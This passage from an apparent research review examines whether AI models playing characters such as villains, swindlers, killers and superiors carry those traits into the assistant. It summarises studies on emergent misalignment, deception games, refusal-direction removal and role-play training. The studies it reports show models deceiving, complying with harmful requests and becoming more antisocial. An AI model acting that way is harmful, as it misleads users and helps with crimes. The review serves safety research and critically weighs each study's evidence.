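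Researchers have also used simulation theory to improve models' answers. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2024) based a two-stage prompting method on it. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let’s Put Ourselves in Sally’s Shoes*, report that a model shows better theory of mind when they write the start of its answer to put the model in the other person's position. Prompting a model to take someone's perspective can evidently help, but the model may not take that perspective unprompted. Other experiments have found that models' predictions of what a character will do often don't match the beliefs they attribute to that character, although the two should agree if the model is running one coherent simulation.

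### An argument from the way people write

One informal argument holds that leakage between simulated characters is built into text prediction. It starts from the observation that writers leave out irrelevant details, so nearly everything they mention matters. Suppose Alice expects to find eggs in the fridge, and the text has reported Bob's private thought that there are none left. In real life, Alice's next words would depend on her expectation and the empty fridge, and Bob's thought would have no influence on them. But for a model predicting the text, Bob's thought is a strong hint that Alice is about to be surprised, so it affects the words the model gives her.

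The same argument extends to the assistant. If the training conversations show only assistants who succeed without a false start, what the user wants becomes an unusually good predictor of what the assistant says. The model may then use one representation for both the user's intention and the assistant's guess about it, when it should keep the two separate. If it misread a real user's intention, it would go ahead without asking. Training that penalises "I don't know" would have a similar effect by teaching the model that every character knows whatever the model knows.

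This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and others have disputed it. One objection is that an assistant is supposed to see the whole conversation, so nothing in it is hidden and could leak. The reply is that the model's guess about the user's intention can still leak. Another objection is that the model may infer too much from context, as a person raised on detective stories might, without confusing one mind with another. The argument is also much stronger for knowledge than for traits. Using Bob's thought to predict Alice improves the prediction, but giving her Bob's bad temper would usually make it worse.

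### Whether a character's beliefs become the model's

A model playing Charles Darwin says that light travels through the aether, an invisible substance that physicists no longer believe exists. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model's internal signal of truth changes along with what it says. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled its output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

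The researchers then had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed, like the one about the aether, and 120 that the character would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. A model that took on Darwin's beliefs should score the aether claim as closer to true. To test how firmly the model held a claim, they also presented it as the model's own statement, then either asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

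The table shows results for Llama after three kinds of training. Open Character Training, a method from Maiya and colleagues, trains a character into the weights. The last row is for a model with emergent misalignment. Researchers tested that model on claims such as denials of historical atrocities, rather than on a character's beliefs.

| Training | Rise on the truth scale | Stood by the claim (%) | Reasoned from the claim (%) |
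|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

Personas set by a prompt or by example answers also changed the truth signal very little. The prompt made the model identify as the character in every test, so a failure to adopt the role doesn't explain the small change. The models stayed in character when they withdrew false claims. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned Darwin admits when challenged that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

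The contrast with emergent misalignment fits the evidence from fine-tuning on stories and code. Speaking for a character who is wrong about physics mostly doesn't change what the model itself treats as true, while training the assistant itself to give bad advice changes this well beyond the subject of the advice. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, since a character model trained with the same recipe and the same number of examples changed less.

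The Open Character Training result is harder to interpret. The 0.12 in the table appears to come from layer 30, where the researchers' original probe could not distinguish true statements from false ones in a check with chat-formatted text. At layer 56, where the probe worked, claims the character believed rose by 0.20 more than claims the character rejected. The trained model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Deep character training therefore probably changes what the model treats as true. But all the character models except those given example answers still had the persona in the system prompt during testing, so the result doesn't show what the model would treat as true as the plain assistant.

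A probe for truth may also miss what matters for safety. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than to whether it is true. And a model can become less safe while still getting facts right. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested, for example, recognised harmful requests and answered them anyway.

Longer conversations may also weaken the separation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The researchers suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation cues. Replaying a script written by a different model produced similar changes, as expected if the changes depend on the text in the context and not on who wrote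 it. These results could conflict with the stable truth signal in the Darwin experiments, or that signal may be stable for a single claim but weaken over many turns.

### Taking the character away at each decision

If simulated characters strongly influenced a model, its choices in a role should depend heavily on which character it is playing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *ANIMASK*. They stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through and let a language model play all the main characters from there. At each choice with consequences, they also asked what the model would do with the character's traits and goals removed, leaving only a name, a location and factual memories. They tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are far more capable than the small open models used in most persona experiments.

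A judge model sorted each action by force: yielding, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing someone, or crossing a line through threats, theft, deception or similar acts. It also judged which kind of action the character called for, based on the character's profile and the situation, without seeing what the character had done. The table covers the 2,824 decisions by characters whose personas stayed intact through repeated interviews. The last two columns give the percentage of decisions in which the model did what the profile called for.

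| The profile calls for | Share of decisions (%) | With the persona (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 4.5 | 67 | 59 |
| Holding back | 6.8 | 69 | 66 |
| Pressing on | 52.9 | 86 | 80 |
| Opposing | 18.3 | 85 | 70 |
| Crossing a line | 17.5 | 80 | 66 |

In about three out of four decisions, the model without the persona already chose something the character would accept. The persona demonstrably changed the kind of action in only 7 to 18% of decisions, depending on the model. When the persona called for crossing a line, the model did something milder a fifth of the time. One character, Isolde Varne, affirmed in every interview that her supremacy stood above any moral restraint, but she backed away from a forceful act that her profile called for, as the model did without the profile. Across all characters, how well a model described its character's traits was almost unrelated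 to how much the persona changed its choices.

Here the model mostly influences the character, which is the opposite of leakage. Only seven of 240 continuations ended with a character achieving a goal, because the characters tended to wait and accommodate one another. If a model stays cautious while playing Isolde, playing her seems unlikely to make it less cautious afterward.

But the last row of the table leaves some doubt, because even without any persona the models crossed a line in 66% of the decisions where the character would have. The context still included the story so far and everything the character had done in it. That earlier conduct may have kept influencing the models after the description was gone, much as dangerous advice can leave traces in a list of yes-or-no answers. Or the situation may have called for a lie, whoever was in it. Zhang and colleagues removed the profile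 but not the history, so their results can't separate these explanations. Making a threat in a story is also different from giving real help with a crime.

### Playing the user

Developers often test AI agents on simulated users, which are language models playing the user's role. These simulated users tend to be too cooperative. They write long, orderly messages and persist with a failing assistant when a real person would have given up. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause in the models' activations.

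They had a model reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's. The average difference between the activations gives a direction for the user role:

v = average of (h_user − h_assistant).

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the topic largely cancels out. The direction pointed away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits tested, especially accommodating, rational and cooperative, though the cosine similarities were modest.

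Steering Qwen 3.5 9B along this direction made its messages sound more like a user's, raising their score from 1.51 to 3.76 on a 1-to-5 scale at the best layer. Steering the other way lowered the score to 1.05. The share of conversations that the simulated user abandoned early rose from 48% to 67%. But the model became no better at judging when a real user would leave, and strong steering made it quit too soon. In longer simulations, steering also exaggerated the behaviour that the user's profile described.

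The model therefore distinguishes the two roles internally, and the assistant's traits still affect what it writes when it plays the user. Marks and colleagues similarly found that Claude's preferences affected a coin flip in the user's voice. Neither result involves a user's traits passing to the assistant. Jeong and colleagues also report that activation along the user direction weakens as a simulation goes on, which suggests that the model gradually returns toward the assistant role. A less cooperative model would not necessarily be less safe, since it might also refuse more requests.

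### Playing against a malicious agent

A model can also encounter a bad character without playing it. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model play games in which each player can cooperate with the others or betray them. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who betray each other get 1 each, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Each game lasted five rounds, with a short chat before every decision.

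In some games, all three players had the same default prompt, which called them competitive game players. In others, one had the default prompt, one had a benevolent prompt and one had a prompt that told it to win by any means, including lies. Before and after each game, the researchers asked the default player yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, across the four antisocial traits: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, believing that the end justifies the means, and willingness to manipulate people.

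| Model | Three default players | With a malicious and a benevolent player |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 |

Chang and colleagues call this misalignment contagion, but the name fits only some of the results. Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial after playing, and more so with a malicious player. GPT-oss barely changed, and Qwen became less antisocial in its answers. Much of DeepSeek's change occurred even when no player was malicious, so the competition itself must have contributed.

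Even Llama's large rise may not have come from simulation. To play well, a model has to predict its opponents, and it may do so by simulating their reasoning. But it also reads their lies and loses points to them. Losing to a liar might make it agree more readily that the end justifies the means, whether or not it simulated the liar's reasoning. The experiment measures the effect of the interaction as a whole, so it can't show how much of the change came from simulating the opponent.

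The change was also temporary, as far as anyone knows. The players answered the questions with the game still in their context, and nothing altered their weights. The researchers measured agreement with statements and did not send harmful requests, so Llama might have refused such requests as often as before.

Repeating the system prompt before every turn worsened the shift in most of the affected traits. Llama's Machiavellianism rose by 45 points with the repetition and by 36 without it. Chang and colleagues argue that the prompt leaves out traits that a model has by default, such as agreeableness. A simpler explanation is that repeating the prompt also repeated its instruction to be competitive. Adding reminders, such as one about treating people with kindness, reduced the rise to 4 points. However, Chang and colleagues took the reminders from the same collection of statements as the questions,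 so some of the improvement may be due to the model repeating what it had just read.

### Making self and other more alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to have more shared states between the assistant and other agents, and found less deception. We would expect the opposite if shared states were dangerous in themselves. They took the idea for this training from research on empathy, in which some neuroscientists hold that people represent their own experiences and other people's in partly the same way.

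In their test, the model shares a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds a cheap object and another an expensive one that both of them want to steal. Bob asks which room has the expensive object, and the model deceives him if it points to the other room. For training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whose plans they describe, such as "You intend to steal" the item and "Bob intends to steal" it. They then adjusted the weights to reduce

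D = mean of (A_self − A_other)²,

where A_self and A_other are the activations for the two prompts at one chosen layer.

Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.3% in Mistral-7B, from 100% to 9.4% in Gemma-2-27B, and from 100% to 2.7% in the 78-billion-parameter CalmeRys. Asking the models to be honest with Bob had made almost no difference. The two larger models also deceived less often in a treasure hunt and an escape room, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of the treasure hunts and 59.2% of the escape rooms.

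After training, the models could still tell themselves from Bob. In a separate scenario, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys 95.2% of the time. Greater overlap therefore doesn't necessarily make a model confuse its own beliefs with someone else's. This is evidence against the idea that the third step of the leakage hypothesis leads automatically to the fourth.

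Overlap is not necessarily safe. Both versions of each training pair involve a thief, and a thief choosing a room for himself would pick the one with the expensive object. Naming that room is also the honest answer to Bob, so the model may have learned only to name it. The honest answer also tells a burglar where the valuables are. A model that treats other people's goals more like its own might deceive them less but also help them more readily with a crime. Carauleanu and colleagues measured deception and general ability but not refusals, so the effect on refusals is unknown. The training also changes the model's weights, which a temporary resemblance during a simulation does not do.

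### An experiment on refusals after simulation

None of these experiments measured whether the assistant refuses fewer harmful requests after simulating a harmful agent. *The Assistant Axis* came close, since it sent harmful requests to models that had just answered in character, but the instruction to play the character was still there. A more direct test would use one harmful agent, such as the swindler, in five kinds of conversation:

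- The model, as the assistant, describes what the swindler wants and believes.
- The model predicts which of several things he will do next.
- The model writes his messages in the first person.
- The model reads the same messages in a document that the user has pasted in.
- The model answers the swindler as his intended victim, while another model writes his side.

Each conversation about the swindler would need a control of the same length about an honest trader, to account for the effects of a long conversation about money. The researchers would then remove every instruction about the swindler and send harmful requests, some about fraud and some about unrelated subjects. They should also send harmless requests, in case the model has merely become more suspicious. They would repeat the tests with the instructions left in, because Radmard's results suggest that bad advice can make a model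 more careful when nothing in the context explains it.

If simulation itself causes leakage, predicting the swindler should lower refusals more than describing him does, even when the two answers contain equally harmful words. If the words cause the leakage, writing his messages should lower refusals about as much as reading them. Any remaining difference between writing and reading would probably come from the chat labels, since the swindler's words would be in the assistant's turn when the model writes them and in the user's turn when it reads them. If refusals drop only after the model has interacted with the swindler as his victim, that would suggest the interaction is the cause. Also measuring activations along the refusal direction would help show whether the swindler's goal was still active when the model answered.

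The test would have to be fairly large. If the assistant normally gives unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests, a rise to 5% would be easy to miss with 200 requests. Researchers would need about 600 requests in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it.

They should also send the same requests in a fresh conversation. With the same weights and no saved notes, the rate should match the starting rate, so a difference too large to be chance would mean that the set-up is faulty or the model has a hidden memory. To look for a lasting effect, they would have to fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each condition's transcripts and test the copies in fresh conversations. Training on the swindler's messages might make a copy less safe even if training on descriptions of him does not.

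## What better social reasoning and role-play cost in safety

Some developers want models that play characters convincingly, and others want models that understand what people think. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. It might play a villain well by copying how villains talk, or work out what a swindler's victim believes without ever speaking as the swindler. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how much each ability reduces safety, by scoring the same model on both that ability and safety.

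### Villains in the training data

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) open *The Rise of Darkness* with an example in which the Joker explains how to make a bomb when a user questions his plan. The answer enriches the story but is also dangerous. They measured role-play quality with SocialBench, which tests how well a model keeps to a character's knowledge and style, and how the character behaves in a group. They measured safety with SafetyBench, whose multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises such things as insults, prejudice and crimes. A model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it, so these safety scores don't measure how often it refuses.

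Tang and colleagues first compared nine chat models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. They turned each model's average safety score S and quality score U into a share for safety,

P_S = e^S / (e^S + e^U),

and a matching share for quality. They read the results as a trade-off in every model. But the two shares always add up to 1, so one has to fall whenever the other rises. A model that scores 0.9 on both tests gets the same shares as one that scores 0.2 on both. The formula can show which score is higher, but not whether improving one lowers the other.

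Their training experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on RoleBench, the dataset Zhao and colleagues used for their 95 role models, and marked 21 of its characters as villains. They then raised the villains' share of the training dialogues from 0 to 50%. As the share grew, the model became worse at recognising offensive and biased content and better at role knowledge and style. The total number of dialogues stayed at about 25,500, so the villains probably caused the change. But part of the improvement in role-play is hard to separate from the decline in safety, because another score that rose measures how well the model plays characters who behave badly in a group.

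Tang and colleagues argue that the danger comes mainly from "risk coupling", when a user's request fits the villain's character. A question about explosives would be riskier for the Joker than a question about breakfast. The training experiment can't test this, since it varied the characters and not the requests. The support for it comes from a training method built on the idea. GPT-4 writes typical provocations for each villain, and a score G measures how closely a user's message resembles them. The method then draws a weight for safety from a normal distribution with mean

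μ = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · sigmoid(k(G − 0.5))

and standard deviation 1 − G. A close match therefore makes a high safety weight more likely. The model writes 20 answers to each of 4,886 villain prompts, and the researchers train it on the answers that an automated scorer rates as safe enough. When they left G out, the safety score fell. That gives the idea some support, but a direct test would send the same risky and harmless requests to both villains and heroes.

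In the full method, the model also writes two target scores before each reply, one for role-play quality and one for safety. The table compares average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO here trained the model to prefer the better of two role-play answers.

| Training | Llama, quality | Llama, safety | Mistral, quality | Mistral, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
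| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.614 | 0.475 | 0.684 | 0.597 |
| Target scores | 0.618 | 0.594 | 0.711 | 0.680 |
| Target scores and risky villain dialogues | 0.633 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.722 |

DPO improved role-play but reduced safety, while training with target scores improved both. Better role-play therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe. This is consistent with SaRFT, which recovered most of the lost refusals without visibly weakening the role-play. Adding the risky dialogues made both models safer still, but on Mistral it lowered role-play quality below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

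The safety columns cover only offensiveness and bias, so we can't tell from them whether the trained Joker would still explain how to make a bomb. His sample answers are reassuring but don't sound much like the Joker, which suggests a loss that the quality score may miss. He says that he never targets innocent people for fun and that he won't hurt children.

### How well models play villains

If safety training gets in the way of playing villains, models should play good characters better than bad ones. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this on leading models of 2025, with 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and supplied a character profile and a scene. Another language model listed every lapse from the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

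S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating and T is the number of times the character speaks. If a character speaks six times and has two lapses, rated 3 and 2, the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The pattern was the same whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character. Reasoning before answering didn't help.

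Yi and colleagues attribute language models' poor portrayals of villains to safety training, which they suspect discourages deceit more strongly than plain aggression. In one scene, two schemers, Maeve and Erawan, try to outwit each other. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and shoving.

Several of their own results fit this explanation poorly. Scores dropped most between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily malicious. Villains, who set out to hurt people, scored only 0.09 lower than egoists. Models lost fewer points on average as cruel villains than as loyal paragons (3.33 against 3.43), although no safety training discourages loyalty. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* share four of their five listed traits, including cruelty and manipulativeness,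 yet models lost 3.70 points as Kate and only 1.89 as Lilith.

Yi and colleagues also claim that villain role-play suffers most in the models with the most safety training. They cite the Claude models, which ranked between 10th and 16th of 18. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked even lower, and the study scored only acting and did not measure how safe each model was.

Schemers may be harder to write because they say one thing while wanting another, and the model has to keep track of both. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having one model play the same villains with and without its refusal direction. If the gap between heroes and villains stayed the same, safety training would probably not be the main cause.

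Poor role-play doesn't guarantee safety either. A model that turns a subtle poisoner into a ranting bully loses points on this benchmark, but it might still name a real poison and the dose.

### Deference to a superior

Teachers sometimes do what the principal asks even when it is wrong, so a realistic simulation of a teacher would too. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested whether models also copy this behaviour. They had a model play both sides of 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One character asked the other for something from Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The table shows the percentage of requests that the other character complied with.

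| Model | Subordinate asks | Superior asks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

All six models complied more often with a superior, which makes the effect fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain. Human raters agreed with only about four-fifths of the automated judge's verdicts. A second table in the same paper gives different figures for the Qwen model, 5.5% and 7.3%, and the discrepancy is as large as the effect. Some of the requests were also mild, such as asking for a dirty joke. Because both characters always had a role, the experiment measures the effect of rank but not the overall effect of role-play on safety.

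Vijjini and colleagues also looked for signs of rank in how the characters spoke. Earlier research found that human leaders say "we" more and "I" less than others. GPT-4.1 reproduced this pattern most strongly, and its compliance also rose most when a superior asked. But Qwen 2.5 7B had the second-largest rise in compliance without reproducing the pattern at all, so realistic speech and unsafe obedience don't seem to depend on each other.

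Instructions also affected harmful compliance and pronoun use differently. GPT-5 complied with at most 0.3% of requests when the prompt described harmful compliance and asked it to avoid it, but it kept much of the difference in pronouns when asked to drop it. A developer could perhaps remove a character's dangerous obedience while keeping its deferential manner, at least in a model that follows such instructions well. The small Llama and Qwen models still complied with between 5.3% and 8.2% of requests. All these effects come from the prompt and should end with the conversation.

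### Personas and theory-of-mind scores

A role can also change how well a model reasons about other people. In *PHAnToM*, Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2024) gave five models of the GPT-3.5 generation eight personas, one for each of the Big Five and Dark Triad traits. The models then answered questions about conversations that some characters had partly missed. The three tasks were to say who had access to a piece of information, who could answer a question about it, and what a character believed.

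The Dark Triad personas caused the largest changes. Llama 2's score for judging who could answer a question fell from 54.6 to 21.6 when it played a Machiavellian and to 26.8 when it played a psychopath. Mistral 7B's score fell by 9.1 and 8.1 points with the same personas. Conscientious and agreeable personas raised both models' scores by 3.8 to 6.6 points.

The Machiavellian persona raised Llama 2's scores on the other two tasks by 6.3 and 4.1 points, and GPT-3.5's by 5.0 and 6.2. These gains contradict Tan and colleagues' conclusion that psychopathy and Machiavellianism impaired theory of mind across all tasks. The worst result, Llama 2's score of 21.6, is also suspicious, because each question had only two possible answers and random guessing would score about 50. A score so far below chance suggests that the persona changed how Llama 2 responded, perhaps by making it favour one answer,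 rather than how well it understood the characters.

A persona can therefore raise or lower a model's theory-of-mind score for reasons unrelated to understanding, which complicates any comparison between social reasoning and safety. If researchers tested theory of mind with the model in its default assistant role, but tested refusals with it playing a villain, the change of role could explain part of the apparent trade-off.

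### Removing refusal to see whether theory of mind changes

If refusal and theory of mind depend on the same mechanisms, damaging one should damage the other. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* by removing the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B and two Gemma 2 models, using the method of Arditi and colleagues. They later repeated the test on the same three models in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026). The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy. The MoToMQA and HI-ToM benchmarks both include questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks that Sally thinks. Only the earlier paper reports results for SimpleToM.

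| Test | Earlier paper | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.38 (p = 0.485) | −1.43 (p = 0.539) |
| HI-ToM | −4.17 (p = 0.063) | +0.17 (p = 0.866) |
| SimpleToM | +0.75 (p = 0.752) | – |

None of the changes is statistically significant, though the intervention was strong enough to change other behaviour. In the later paper, the models rated their own mental life at 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 10, up from 2.17, and attributed more mind to animals, chatbots and the natural world.

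These results are decent evidence that the three models don't need their refusal direction to reason about beliefs. They are much weaker evidence that a developer can train theory of mind without harming refusals, because Kim and colleagues changed refusal and measured theory of mind, and the developer would do the reverse. Training a model to reason better about beliefs could still weaken its refusals, even if removing the refusal direction leaves that reasoning intact.

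The interventions also differ. Removing one direction is a narrow change that lasts only while the researchers apply it, whereas training adjusts many weights at once and can disrupt behaviour that the training data doesn't cover. For example, training on mathematics disrupted refusals in Yong and Bach's models.

The later MoToMQA change was not statistically significant, but judging from its p-value, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about three. The two papers come from the same team and use the same models, so they don't count as independent confirmation. Kim and colleagues also mention that early in their work, suppressing claims of consciousness lowered theory-of-mind scores, and that this changed as new models came out. The two may therefore be separable only in some generations of models.

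The researchers also found that the refusal and theory-of-mind directions in Llama-3-8B were 86 degrees apart, almost a right angle, both before and after instruction training. But Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers. The angle in an existing model also doesn't predict what new training would do.

### Training a model to reason about beliefs

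Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a further weakness in HI-ToM when they trained a model on it in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. The model did better on the harder questions than on the easier ones, and its reasoning made little sense. For example, a question might ask where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks the beans are. A model can usually answer correctly by ignoring Emma and naming the place where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule gives the right answer to 95% of all HI-ToM questions, so a model that follows it could lose much of its theory of mind without its score falling.

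Zhong and colleagues found such shortcuts in four of eight popular datasets. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one of them, ExploreToM, raised its accuracy on that dataset from 62.0% to about 95% but lowered its accuracy on HI-ToM from 43.6% to about 35%. A company that looked only at the ExploreToM score would think it had greatly improved the model's understanding of people.

They then trained models on four datasets that had passed their check for shortcuts. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and gets one point for the right format and one for the right answer. The table shows the accuracy of the same Qwen model on OpenToM, a set of questions about short stories.

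| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.4 |
| Perspective-taking prompt | 49.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 78.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1 |

The prompt in the second row is the two-stage method that Wilf and colleagues based on simulation theory. It added only about three points, but it doesn't change the weights, so any harm to safety would end with the conversation. Reinforcement learning added more than 40 points, and any harm it did to refusals would persist across conversations.

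There are two reasons to check for such harm, which accuracy on story questions can't reveal. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and Zhong and colleagues set this penalty to zero because they found it unnecessary for theory of mind. SaRFT uses the same kind of penalty to protect refusals, so the penalty may matter for safety even if theory of mind doesn't require it. The training also has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and in Yong and Bach's study, such reasoning led models to answer harmful requests.

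### Training on a murder mystery

In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models on murder mystery games, in which players use theory of mind against opponents. One character is the killer. The players talk, gather clues and vote. The villagers win if they vote for the killer, and otherwise the killer wins.

After each game, the method labels everything the winners did as good and everything the losers did as bad. It picks equal numbers of winners and losers so that the larger side doesn't dominate the data. If the killer beats four villagers, for example, training uses the killer's moves and those of one randomly chosen villager. The method therefore rewards a lie that helps the killer escape as much as a deduction that helps the villagers catch him.

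Training improved Qwen-2.5-7B's scores for conversation, staying in character and handling trust in most conditions, but the win rates were less favourable. The table shows the percentage of games the killer won in a simple and a complex version of the game.

| Trained side | Simple game | Complex game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.3 | 41.9 |
| Killer only | 58.9 | 53.1 |
| Villagers only | 74.4 | 57.3 |
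| Both | 70.7 | 59.2 |

In the complex game, training made the killer more likely to avoid being caught. Trained villagers lost more often than untrained ones in both games, although they investigated more. Higher social scores evidently didn't make them better at identifying the liar.

The effect of such training on the assistant probably depends on how the model interprets the examples. By the reasoning of Marks and colleagues, a model that lies because it has been cast as the killer in a game should learn to act rather than to deceive. But Cai and colleagues also report gains in mathematics and in following instructions, so some of what the model learns carries over outside the game, and deceptive habits might too. Researchers could test this by sending the trained model harmful requests in a fresh conversation and checking its ordinary answers for deceit.

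### A worked comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a company is choosing between two ways to improve a chat model's theory of mind. One rewards correct answers to questions about beliefs, and the other rewards wins in a game of deception. The company trains one copy of the model with each method and a control copy on arithmetic, using the same number of steps and the same kind of written reasoning.

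It then tests every copy on 1,000 harmful requests, first as the plain assistant and then with a villain persona in the system prompt. All the numbers in this table are invented percentages.

| Copy | Theory-of-mind score | Unsafe answers, plain assistant | Unsafe answers, villain persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 2 | 17 |
| Arithmetic (control) | 51 | 6 | 22 |
| Belief questions | 70 | 8 | 24 |
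| Deception game | 62 | 6.5 | 35 |

Compared with the original model, training on belief questions raised unsafe answers from the plain assistant by 6 points. But arithmetic alone raised them by 4, so only the other 2 points can come from learning about beliefs. Measured against the control, the two methods compare as follows:

- Belief questions gained 19 points in theory of mind and cost 2 points of safety, with or without the villain.
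- The deception game gained 11 points and cost 0.5 points as the plain assistant, but 13 points with the villain persona.

The game makes the model much more dangerous when a user asks it to play a villain, but a company that tested only the plain assistant would miss this and consider the game the safer method. The game would look even better if the company divided each method's loss of safety by its gain in theory of mind, at about 0.05 points lost per point gained, compared with 0.11 for belief questions. To compare the methods fairly, the company could also stop training on belief questions when the copy trained that way reaches a score of 62, and then compare unsafe answers at the same level of skill.

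The control helps to explain the harm, but the company should base its decision to release the model on the total rate of unsafe answers. Whatever the cause, users of the copy trained on belief questions would get unsafe answers to 8% of harmful requests. The company should also test the model on harmless requests, since a copy that refused everything would have a perfect safety score.

With 1,000 requests per copy, the 2-point gap between 6% and 8% could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.2 points. The company would need about 2,500 requests per copy for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The 13-point gap is far too large to be explained by which requests were sampled, but it could still be due to chance variation in a single training run, so the company should train each copy several times from different random starting points.
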